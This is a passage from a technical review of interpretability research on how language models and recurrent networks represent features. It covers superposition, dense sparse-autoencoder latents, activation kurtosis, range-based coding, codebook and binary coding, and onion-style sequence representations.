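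Work since these 2022 results has shown that input sparsity is only one influence on how many features a model represents per dimension. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained similar models with $n = 1{,}000$ features and $m$ between 10 and 100 dimensions. They held the data fixed and varied the weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights a little at every step. They then measured the fraction of features with a vector longer than ½. With strong weight decay, this fraction was about $m/n$, or roughly one feature per dimension. With weak or negative weight decay, which pushed the vectors towards length 1, the models represented nearly all 1,000 features. A researcher therefore can't infer the number of features per dimension from the sparsity of the data alone.

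The width a layer needs also depends on how many features are active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that about $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough for a linear readout to recover every one of $m$ features, to within a fixed error, on every input with at most $k$ features active. They also proved that the width cannot be much smaller. Each active feature can add interference, so each may contribute only $1/k$ of the permitted error. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so halving the overlap takes four times as many dimensions. Doubling the number of features active at once therefore quadruples the required width, while going from a thousand features in total to a million only doubles it.

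Nonlinear methods that search for the sparsest explanation of a vector need a width of only about $k \log(m/k)$. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout does not help much. They require accuracy on every permitted input, whereas the example of two features in one dimension, where the ReLU was essential, required only low average error. The one-dimensional code always fails when both features are present, but its average error is low because such inputs are rare.

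### Estimating the number of features in trained models

The formula for $D^*$ requires the feature directions, which nobody knows for a language model. Liu and colleagues instead treated tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, as the features. Their directions are known because each token has its own row in the model's output matrix. They examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. From the lengths of the rows and the overlaps between them, they concluded that all four families are in strong superposition.

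This is good evidence about the output layer but little evidence about features in the middle of a network. The output layer has more tokens than dimensions by design. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$ in larger models, as the toy model predicts, but randomly chosen directions would show the same trend.

Bereska and colleagues developed an estimate that can be used on any layer for which somebody has trained an SAE. They add up each latent's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives a share $p_i$ for each latent. The number of effective features $F$ is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing by the number of neurons $N$ gives features per dimension:

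$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Four latents with equal shares of the total activation count as 4 effective features, so $F = 4$. If one latent has 70% of the total activation and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Rare or weak latents count for less than common or strong ones, so $F$ is much smaller than a plain count of latents.

To test the measure, they trained 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, then trained an SAE on each. The SAE estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' own weights. A version of Elhage and colleagues' measure failed when applied to the SAEs' weights, giving 0.1 to 0.7 features per dimension, while the reference values ranged from 1 to 4.

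The measure also gave plausible results on tasks without sparse inputs. Bereska and colleagues compressed the activations of small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence into fewer and fewer dimensions. The reversal models used about 12 effective features and the sorting models about 10. Once the number of dimensions reached the number of effective features, further compression damaged performance without producing superposition. They think this happened because these tasks need most features on every input. The evidence is indirect, but it is what we would expect from the toy models.

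Dropout switches off random units during training, which encourages a network to spread each feature over several units. In one experiment, more dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Individual units can therefore become harder to interpret even as the layer as a whole represents fewer features.

In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the number of effective features was highest in an early multilayer perceptron, where about 21,000 latents were active at some point. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000 and describes this as 20 times the number of neurons. With 5,600, the ratio would be about 11. Both counts are much larger than the number of neurons, but the discrepancy is another reason to use the measure for comparisons, as the paper advises, and not as a literal count.

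The result also depends on the SAE. In networks trained on a simple logical task, the number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the number kept growing because the SAE split single features into several latents.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic explanation of why larger dictionaries keep finding more features. They assume that every activation vector is a sparse sum of features from a fixed set, whose size is unknown and probably very large. Under this assumption and some conditions on the data, they prove that an SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70%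 of the features in SAEs with around 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes.

This supports the idea that SAEs find a stable core of features, although 30% of the features did not persist in this way. It also means that small dictionaries are biased towards features with high activation density. The number of features found therefore depends mainly on the size of the dictionary, and no one has yet shown where that number would stop growing in a language model.

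### SAE latents that are active much of the time

Although SAE training penalises activity, many SAEs contain latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Some researchers suspected that these were artefacts of the training procedure, and one group added a penalty to the SAE's loss to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that they arise mostly because the language model's activations contain information that is present nearly all the time, which the SAE has to represent.

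They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Most of their analysis uses Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents for each layer. Dense latents are a small minority. At layer 25, the last layer, their figures imply about 105 of them, less than 1% of that layer's latents. But these dense latents account for at least ten of the latents active on an average token.

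#### Opposite pairs

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues define an antipodality score for each latent $i$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\left[\cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)\right]$$

The vector $e_i$ contains the encoder weights that activate the latent, and $d_i$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The cosine is −1 for opposite vectors. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is about 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues checked for such duplicates and found none. Most latents with a density above 0.3 had a partner that gave them a score above 0.9. The trend also appeared in GPT-2 and in SAEs with a different activation function.

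Dense latents probably form opposite pairs because a latent's activation can't be negative. A quantity that can be positive or negative therefore needs two latents, one for each side of zero. If it is positive on about half of all tokens, each latent will have a density of up to about 0.5. Both latents in a dense pair describe the same quantity, so a count of latents includes it twice. The opposite pairs in the toy models look similar, but their two directions belong to separate features that rarely occur together.

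#### Removing the dense subspace

In the main test of the artefact view, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then removed the part of every activation vector that lay in this subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. They repeated the procedure with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

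The new SAEs learned almost no dense latents once the dense subspace was removed, but the control SAEs still learned them. If the training procedure alone produced dense latents, they should have reappeared in both cases. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

This is strong evidence that dense latents come from something in the activations, but weaker evidence that the language model uses each of them. Although the control matched the number of latents, the dense subspace probably contains far more of the activations' variance than an equal number of rare latents do. SAEs are trained to reconstruct variance, so they might assign dense latents to any large and persistent component, even one that hardly affects the model's output. Showing that the model uses a particular latent requires evidence about how that latent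 behaves.

#### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six classes with automated tests.

| Class | What the activity follows | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The topic of the current passage | Steering changes the topic correctly in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
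| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder weight lies in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" | Word type predicts activity with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
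| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The position latents are an intuitive example of dense features. A model always needs a rough measure of how far it is into a sentence, for instance to predict a full stop, so there is no reason for this information to be sparse. Adding artificial line breaks for formatting did not affect the paragraph latents, so they were not simply counting line breaks.

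There is evidence that some nullspace latents, which mostly write to directions that the model's output matrix maps almost to zero, have a causal role. At layer 25, about 0.4% of all latents met this criterion, but three quarters of those were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense latents. Removing certain nullspace latents changed the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. The effect shrank considerably when Sun and colleagues froze the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before the output. This suggests that the model makes its predictions less certain by adding length to the residual stream in directions that barely affect the output, so that the rescaling shrinks the components that determine the predictions. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their purpose is unknown.

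The context-binding latents are the most surprising class, because their meaning seems to change from one text to another. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, Sun and colleagues steered the model along each direction of a pair while it continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 best-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might still stand for some general property that nobody has described, but a fixed label based on examples from many texts would miss what these directions do within one text.

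The alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of large groups of tokens with the same first letter. Layer 25 had 114 of them, of which 21 were dense. The principal-component class is much smaller. A single pair of opposite latents usually reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance, and the other dense latents contribute little to it. This counts against the simplest version of the artefact view, in which the SAE uses dense latents only to copy the largest components of the activations.

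#### Changes across layers

The share of latents that are dense is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Brief increases in the first five layers come mostly from meaningful-word latents with densities only slightly above the threshold. Sun and colleagues attribute these increases to variation in SAE training because they disappear at a threshold of 0.2.

The kinds of dense latents change more across layers than their number does. Latents that track sentence and paragraph position are prominent before layer 10, context-binding latents appear in the middle layers, and alphabet latents become dense only at the very end, just before the model outputs a token. Sun and colleagues also measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by dense latents in different layers. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers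 differ sharply from both. The subspaces spanned by randomly chosen non-dense latents barely overlapped from one layer to the next. The persistence of the dense subspaces is hard to explain as noise, because each layer's SAE was trained separately.

#### What remains of the artefact view

The claim in the paper's title is broader than its evidence, because Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and mostly in a single language model. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. High-frequency latents also appear in binary sparse coding, which restricts each latent to being on or off, so they are not limited to the usual kinds of SAE, but this does not mean that all of them are meaningful.

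Individual directions are also uncertain, even where the subspace is real. The SAE finds the directions of rare features partly because using them reduces the number of latents active at a time. If two features are active on nearly every token, any mixture of their directions works about as well, so training does little to favor the directions the model uses. For example, latents for sentence and paragraph position were difficult to tell apart. Deleting dense latents from a dictionary would therefore discard real information, while labelling them one by one may split that information differently from how the model does. It is safer to treat the dense subspace as a unit and look within it for quantities that are likely to be present on every token, such as position or uncertainty.

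## Value ranges of on/off and graded signals

Activation density measures how often a unit is active, not how strongly. A latent that is active on half of all tokens might carry an on/off signal, such as whether a token is inside a quotation, or a graded one, such as the token's distance from the start of the sentence. The distribution of the latent's values helps to separate these cases. An on/off signal should produce two narrow clusters, one for absence and one for presence, while a graded signal should fill a range.

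### Skew and kurtosis

Two statistics are common summaries of a distribution's shape. For a unit whose activation $x$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across inputs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{E\left[(x-\mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{E\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs. Skew is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long tail of high values. Kurtosis depends mostly on values far from the mean, because a value five standard deviations away contributes 625 times as much as a value one standard deviation away. Some papers subtract 3 and report the result as excess kurtosis, so that a Gaussian has a value of 0.

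For a signal that is 1 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, the formulas become

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3$$

| Signal | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 3 |
| On for 1% of inputs | 9.85 | 98 |
| On for half of inputs | 0 | 1 |
| On for 21% of inputs | 1.4 | 3 |
| On for 1% of inputs, with any strength from 0 to 1 equally likely | 12.9 | 178 |

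When the signal is on for 1% of inputs, its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.0995. The value 1 is then 9.95 standard deviations above the mean and contributes $0.01 \times 9.95^4 \approx 98$ to the kurtosis, while the zeros contribute almost nothing. When the signal is on for half of inputs, both values are one standard deviation from the mean. The fourth power of each standardized value is 1, so the kurtosis is 1, the lowest value any distribution can have.

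Kurtosis therefore detects whether a signal is rare, not whether it is binary. The kurtosis of the three on/off signals in the table ranges from 1 to 98, and the rare graded signal has a higher kurtosis than any of them. The signal that is on for 21% of inputs has the same kurtosis as a Gaussian. Its skew distinguishes it from a Gaussian, but some discrete signals match a Gaussian on both statistics. For example, a unit that outputs −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities of ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙ has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, as a Gaussian does.

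Researchers therefore need to look at the histogram as well. For a rare signal, they need to plot the active inputs separately, since a spike of zeros would otherwise hide the distribution of the active values. The sample must also be large enough, because a signal that is on for 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of 100.

Histograms can mislead too. A graded unit that tracks a word's position in its sentence will show two clusters if the researcher tests it only on first and last words. Interference from other features also blurs on/off signals. Two equally common Gaussian clusters of the same width merge into a single peak when their means are less than two standard deviations apart.

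### Kurtosis across the coordinates of one vector

The calculations so far follow one unit across many inputs. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) instead calculated kurtosis across all the coordinates of a single token's activation vector, then averaged the result over many tokens. They wanted to test whether the residual stream lacks a privileged basis, as the theory of transformers suggests.

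If no axes are special, each feature should point in a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space behave like draws from a Gaussian, and a sum of Gaussian values is also Gaussian, so the kurtosis should be close to 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the measured kurtosis was far higher. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. After a random rotation of the vectors, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

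A few coordinates can produce a high score. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the last is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. But if that coordinate is 20 for every token, it carries no information about the input. The test can reveal special axes, but it can't show whether the signals along them are on/off or graded. A kurtosis of 3 is also inconclusive, because features with Gaussian strengths could produce it even on special axes.

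Elhage and colleagues ruled out the model's normalisation step as the cause and found strong evidence against limited numerical precision. They suspected Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that rescales each weight's update separately, which makes it depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Caples and Neuhaus later tested this in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with the other method, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result is convincing for a small model, but they present it as conclusive for transformer language models in general.

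The dependence on axes also appears inside attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated query and key weights. The two models did not diverge under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and the products of their query and key weights ended up 56% apart. These experiments support the proposed mechanism but do not test the residual stream directly.

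*S2D* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that the directions of such outliers carry meaning but their extreme size is mostly a by-product of the optimiser. Changing the optimiser late may not help much. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon, which doesn't depend on the axes the way Adam does, for distilling language models. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two and about equal on two. The models' earlier training may have left outliers that distillation didn't remove.

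Outliers also affect the evaluation of SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an SAE can reconstruct the direction of greatest variance accurately while making substantial errors in everything else. A good overall reconstruction score can therefore hide the loss of most of the smaller signals.

### Concepts as ranges of a neuron's values

A unit that responds to several concepts might still distinguish them by how strongly it responds. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) proposed that each concept has its own range of values within a neuron. Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's hidden state vector in the residual stream, not outputs of an activation function.

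To find the range for a concept such as business news, they collect a neuron's values on texts about business and calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The range is

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

which contains nearly 99% of a Gaussian distribution. If a neuron's values on business texts have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, its range for business is 1.5 to 2.5. Two concepts with the same standard deviation have completely separate ranges only if their means are at least five standard deviations apart.

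#### Shape and overlap

Haider and colleagues studied BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on labelled text datasets, including AG-News (four news topics), Emotions (six emotions) and DBPedia-14 (14 kinds of encyclopaedia article).

Within a single concept, the values were close to Gaussian. In Llama, the average skew was near 0 and the average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0, depending on the dataset. An average skew near 0 could hide neurons with opposite skews, but the largest gap between a neuron's cumulative distribution and a Gaussian's was below 10 percentage points for at least 91% of neurons. The three-valued signal described earlier would have a gap of 33 points. These neurons therefore have graded values within each concept.

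But the Gaussian shape doesn't show that the network uses ranges as a format. By the same reasoning as in the kurtosis test, a coordinate of a distributed code should look roughly Gaussian because it adds up contributions from many features. If a topic is a direction spread over hundreds of coordinates, it will also shift the mean of each one. Each coordinate, examined separately, would then have a different bell curve for each topic, even though each topic is a single direction.

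According to the abstract, the distributions have "minimal overlap", but the results in an appendix are less clear-cut. The appendix compares the values for every pair of concepts and sorts the comparisons by how much the two distributions overlap.

| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 86% | 4% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 23% | 24% |
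| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 27% | 24% |
| Llama | AG-News | 18% | 28% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4% | 42% |

For emotions in Llama, heavy overlap was about ten times as common as slight overlap. The clearer separation in BERT and GPT-2 may partly reflect their fine-tuning, which trained them to sort texts into the same classes that the researchers measured. Llama had no such fine-tuning. Overlap also varied by layer in GPT-2, where the distributions for different topics overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

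#### Intervention tests

To test whether the ranges matter to the model's output, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one concept at a time. They selected half of the neurons in GPT-2's penultimate layer and 30% of those in Llama's. One method set the selected neurons to zero on every input, and the other set each one to zero only when its value fell within the target concept's range. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the target concept and for the others.

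| Model and dataset | Whole neuron: target | Whole neuron: others | Range only: target | Range only: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

The range method removed the target concept about as well as the whole-neuron method, with less damage to the other concepts and to Llama's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with the range method and to about 12 with the whole-neuron method.

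Some of this advantage follows from the design, because the range method leaves a neuron alone whenever its value is outside the range, and so usually changes fewer values on texts about other concepts. The results show that the values differ between concepts, which is useful for editing a model, but not that later layers treat each range as a separate signal. In Llama, even the range method removed about half to two thirds of the accuracy on the other concepts in these two datasets.

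Another comparison in the paper gives better evidence about format. Instead of zeroing neurons, the researchers subtracted a single direction from Llama's residual stream. They calculated this direction from the difference between the average activations for one news topic and for the other three. For two of the four topics, subtracting it reduced accuracy on the target topic by 98 points and on the other topics by only 1 and 3 points. A narrower version of range masking reduced accuracy on the other topics by 34 and 39 points. At least in this model, those two topics behave more like directions than like ranges within neurons.

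The direction failed for one topic, where it reduced target accuracy by 3 points, while range masking reduced it by 95. The direction also increased perplexity slightly more than range masking did for every topic. Neither description fits all four topics well.

Haider and colleagues also applied range masking to SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of about 16,000 latents. Masking whole latents increased perplexity by 9.5, while masking ranges increased it by only 1.0. Accuracy on other concepts fell by 14 points with range masking and by 17 with whole-latent masking. They interpret these results to mean that the latents still mix related concepts. The results could also mean that a latent represents one graded property whose typical strength varies by topic.

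### Codebook features

If strength carried no information, a network should work just as well with signals that are only on or off. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built this assumption into the network itself. They replaced a layer's activation vector $a$ with a sum of vectors from a learned list, the codebook:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

The set $S$ contains the $k$ codes $c_i$ whose directions are closest to that of $a$. Each chosen code enters the sum at full size, so the network can't pass on how strongly that code was present. The comparison of directions also doesn't depend on the length of $a$.

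In one experiment, a small transformer was trained to continue sequences from a system with 100 states. Individual codes identified the states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Replacing a state's codes with those of another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the new state. However, the constraint reduced the share of valid transitions in the sequences this model generated from 97% to 64%. Versions with more active codes did much better.

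The method also worked on ordinary text. In a language model with 410 million parameters, activating codes for football increased the share of generated texts that mentioned it from 7.5% to 95%. The model's loss was 2.41 without codes and 2.74 with eight active codes per attention head, about the same as that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

These networks had been fine-tuned to work with the codes, so the experiments show that a network can adapt to a discrete format, not that it already uses one. In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues left the language model's weights unchanged and trained only the codebooks to reconstruct its activations. Performance was significantly worse, which suggests that the original model did not already use a discrete format.

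### Binary sparse coding

SAEs normally keep the strength of each latent, but researchers often label latents by looking at their strongest activations. The weaker ones can be harder to explain. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) sets a minimum activation for the texts used to interpret a feature and describes this threshold as a trade-off between the number of interpretable features and their quality. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a latent whose top 70% of activations occur in the documentation inside Python code, while its weaker activations occur in a wider range of texts.

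They tested what happens when a latent has no strength to vary. Their binary SAE computes

$$\hat x = W_d\,B\big(\text{TopK}(W_e x + b_e)\big) + b_d$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero, and $B$ then replaces every positive value with 1. The function $B$ is flat except for a jump at zero, so its slope is useless for gradient descent. During training, the researchers used the slope of a smooth S-shaped function instead. Unlike in the codebook experiments, they didn't fine-tune the language model to work with on/off signals.

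Most of their results concern skip-transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder uses a layer of sparse latents to predict a multilayer perceptron's output from its input, and a skip-transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output. The researchers trained binary and continuous versions on the 135-million-parameter and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of the language model SmolLM2.

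#### The cost of removing strength

The binary versions reconstructed activations less accurately than the continuous versions, and inserting them into the language model increased its next-token prediction error more. Reconstruction is worse because a binary latent must add the same vector every time it is active. If a feature appears with strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, a single binary latent does best by using the average strength of 1, which leaves an error of 0.5 at each end. The larger increase in prediction error is evidence that the language model uses at least some of the lost information.

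#### Interpretability scores

To score a latent, Quirke and colleagues gave a language model 40 passages that activated it, drawn from the full range of strengths, and asked for an explanation. A language model then used the explanation to distinguish 50 activating passages from 50 random ones. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. In the "detection" version, the model judges whether a passage contains an activation, and in the "fuzzing" version, it judges whether a highlighted token has one.

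In the smaller model, binary latents matched or exceeded continuous ones on the fuzzing score when each latent counted equally, but often scored lower when latents were weighted by how often they were active.

The two averages can differ greatly. Suppose 99 latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one is active on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is about 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57, because the one frequent latent accounts for most of the activity. The binary coders had frequent latents like this one, which tended to score low. In layer 9, the most frequent binary latent was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no continuous latent was active on more than 10%.

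Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into the frequent latents. Binary numbers illustrate how this could happen. Three on/off latents that add 4, 2 and 1 units of the same direction can represent every whole strength from 0 to 7. If all eight strengths are equally common, each latent is active half of the time. The smallest is active for strengths 1, 3, 5 and 7, which nobody would recognise as a concept. The paper doesn't show that its frequent latents work like this, but a graded quantity could become uninterpretable in this way when its representation has to be binary.

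#### How general the reversal is

In the larger model, the binary latents stayed ahead even after weighting.

| Score, SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

These figures come from a single training run of each version, with a different optimiser from the one used for most coders on the smaller model. They show that the reversal isn't universal, but they can't establish that binary coding works better in larger models.

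A separate test measured how well a few latents could predict whether named concepts were present. According to the paper's text, binary latents did worse than continuous ones before fine-tuning, but in its results table they did better in three of the four layers.

One binary latent for words about searching received perfect interpretability scores even though it was inactive on some uses of "search". The random comparison passages rarely contained such words, so the test was unlikely to reveal the missed uses.

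#### Implications for the format

Quirke and colleagues describe their result as mainly negative and don't recommend binary coders for most purposes. They suggest that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate, since it reappeared in frequent latents after they removed weak activations. The evidence also fits a narrower explanation, that on/off latents are the wrong format for some information. Sentence position, for example, which Sun and colleagues found in dense latents, is graded and present on nearly every token, so a dictionary of on/off latents has to divide it among several of them. If this explanation is right, the result doesn't mean that activations are hard to decompose in general.

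Their proposal for future work is compatible with this explanation. They suggest dictionaries with both binary and continuous latents, in proportions that depend on the data, because some concepts are naturally discrete and others vary by degree.

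## Information carried by a vector's length

In most of the codes described so far, a feature's strength represents how much of a property is present. A network can also use strength to distinguish items that share the same directions, for example by adding the vector for the first word of a list at full length and the vector for the second at a tenth of that length. A search for directions in such a code can find the words but not their order.

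### Two items in the same directions

Suppose item A has the vector (1, 0) and item B has (0, 1), and the network multiplies the second item in a sequence by 0.1 before adding it to the first.

| Sequence | Vector |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

To read the vector (1, 0.1), the network picks the item with the largest coordinate, which is A. It then subtracts A's vector, leaving (0, 0.1). The largest coordinate now belongs to B, so B is the second item. For (1.1, 0), the first item is again A, but subtracting A's vector leaves (0.1, 0), so the second item is also A.

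A linear probe can read the first item but not the second. The two coordinates always add up to 1.1, so a linear probe amounts to a cut-off on one of them. The second coordinate is 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, in the order of the table. A cut-off at 0.5 separates the sequences that start with A from those that start with B. But the sequences that end in A and those that end in B alternate along this scale, so no single cut-off separates them.

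In longer sequences, each item must be less than half the size of the one before, or the later items could together outweigh the first. With a factor of 0.6, the sequence A, B, B, B would give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, so the network would read B first. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy model with a factor of 0.4. All five trained copies repeated the test sequences perfectly.

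### Recurrent networks on a repeat task

The toy model illustrates a format that the researchers found in trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry what they have read in a single state vector. Each network received one to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a marker, and then had to repeat the sequence. During the repetition, it received each of its own outputs as the next input. The researchers used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state as

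$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the new content, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the gate $z_t$ controls how much new content enters each coordinate. The trained networks had states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions. The 48-dimensional networks repeated 95% of the test sequences exactly, the 64-dimensional ones repeated 97%, and the rest repeated essentially all of them.

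The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions that no other position uses. To test it, Csordás and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and learned a rotation of the state and an assignment of each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied the values in the dimensions assigned to certain positions from one sequence's state into another's. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output the second sequence with the first sequence's tokens at those positions and no other changes.

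This worked in the largest networks but not in the smaller ones, so the researchers tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network could use such pairs to continue a sequence by looking up the token it has just produced. Editing these subspaces worked in medium-sized networks too, but failed in the two smallest sizes. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced exactly the intended sequence, including edits based on the third hypothesis, the "onion" account.

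| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The table shows a more gradual change with network size than the paper's introduction describes. According to the introduction, networks with 48 or 64 dimensions have only the onion solution, while those with 128 or more have position-specific linear subspaces. In the table, the pair edit works only about half the time at 128 dimensions, and subspaces for single positions aren't reliable until 512.

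#### The onion edit

The third hypothesis came from observing the gates. In a 1,024-dimensional network, the gates for different coordinates closed sharply at different times, which gave each position in the sequence its own coordinates. In a 64-dimensional network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered the same coordinates at a smaller scale than the last. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the outer layer, the first token, to reach the next.

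To replace one token with another at position $j$, they added the difference between the two tokens' vectors at the scale for that position:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{new} - e_{old}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

The token vectors $e$ and the scaling parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned for the edit. In the two-item example, changing A, B to A, A means adding 0.1 × (1, −1) to (1, 0.1), which gives (1.1, 0), the correct vector for A, A. The edit succeeded 87% of the time in the 64-dimensional networks, but only 21% of the time when the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1.

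A successful onion edit alone doesn't identify the format, since it also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, where every position has its own subspace. The formula has a separate scale for each coordinate, so it can imitate gates that close one after another. The case for onions in small networks therefore depends on the other edits failing and on two further tests.

To check whether the subspace method could work in small networks at all, the researchers trained networks that did not receive their own outputs during the repetition, so they could not peel off one token at a time. The pair edit succeeded 95% of the time in networks with 64 dimensions, but only 18% of the time in those with 48. The 48-dimension networks had not learned the task well, so the control provides little evidence about the smallest size.

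The other test used probes to decode the whole sequence from the state of the original 64-dimensional networks. A linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, and a small nonlinear probe recovered 4%. A probe that read one token, subtracted it at the right scale and then read the next recovered 97%. In the networks without feedback, the linear probe recovered 89%. Networks of the same size, trained on the same sequences, therefore used different formats depending on how they later read their memory.

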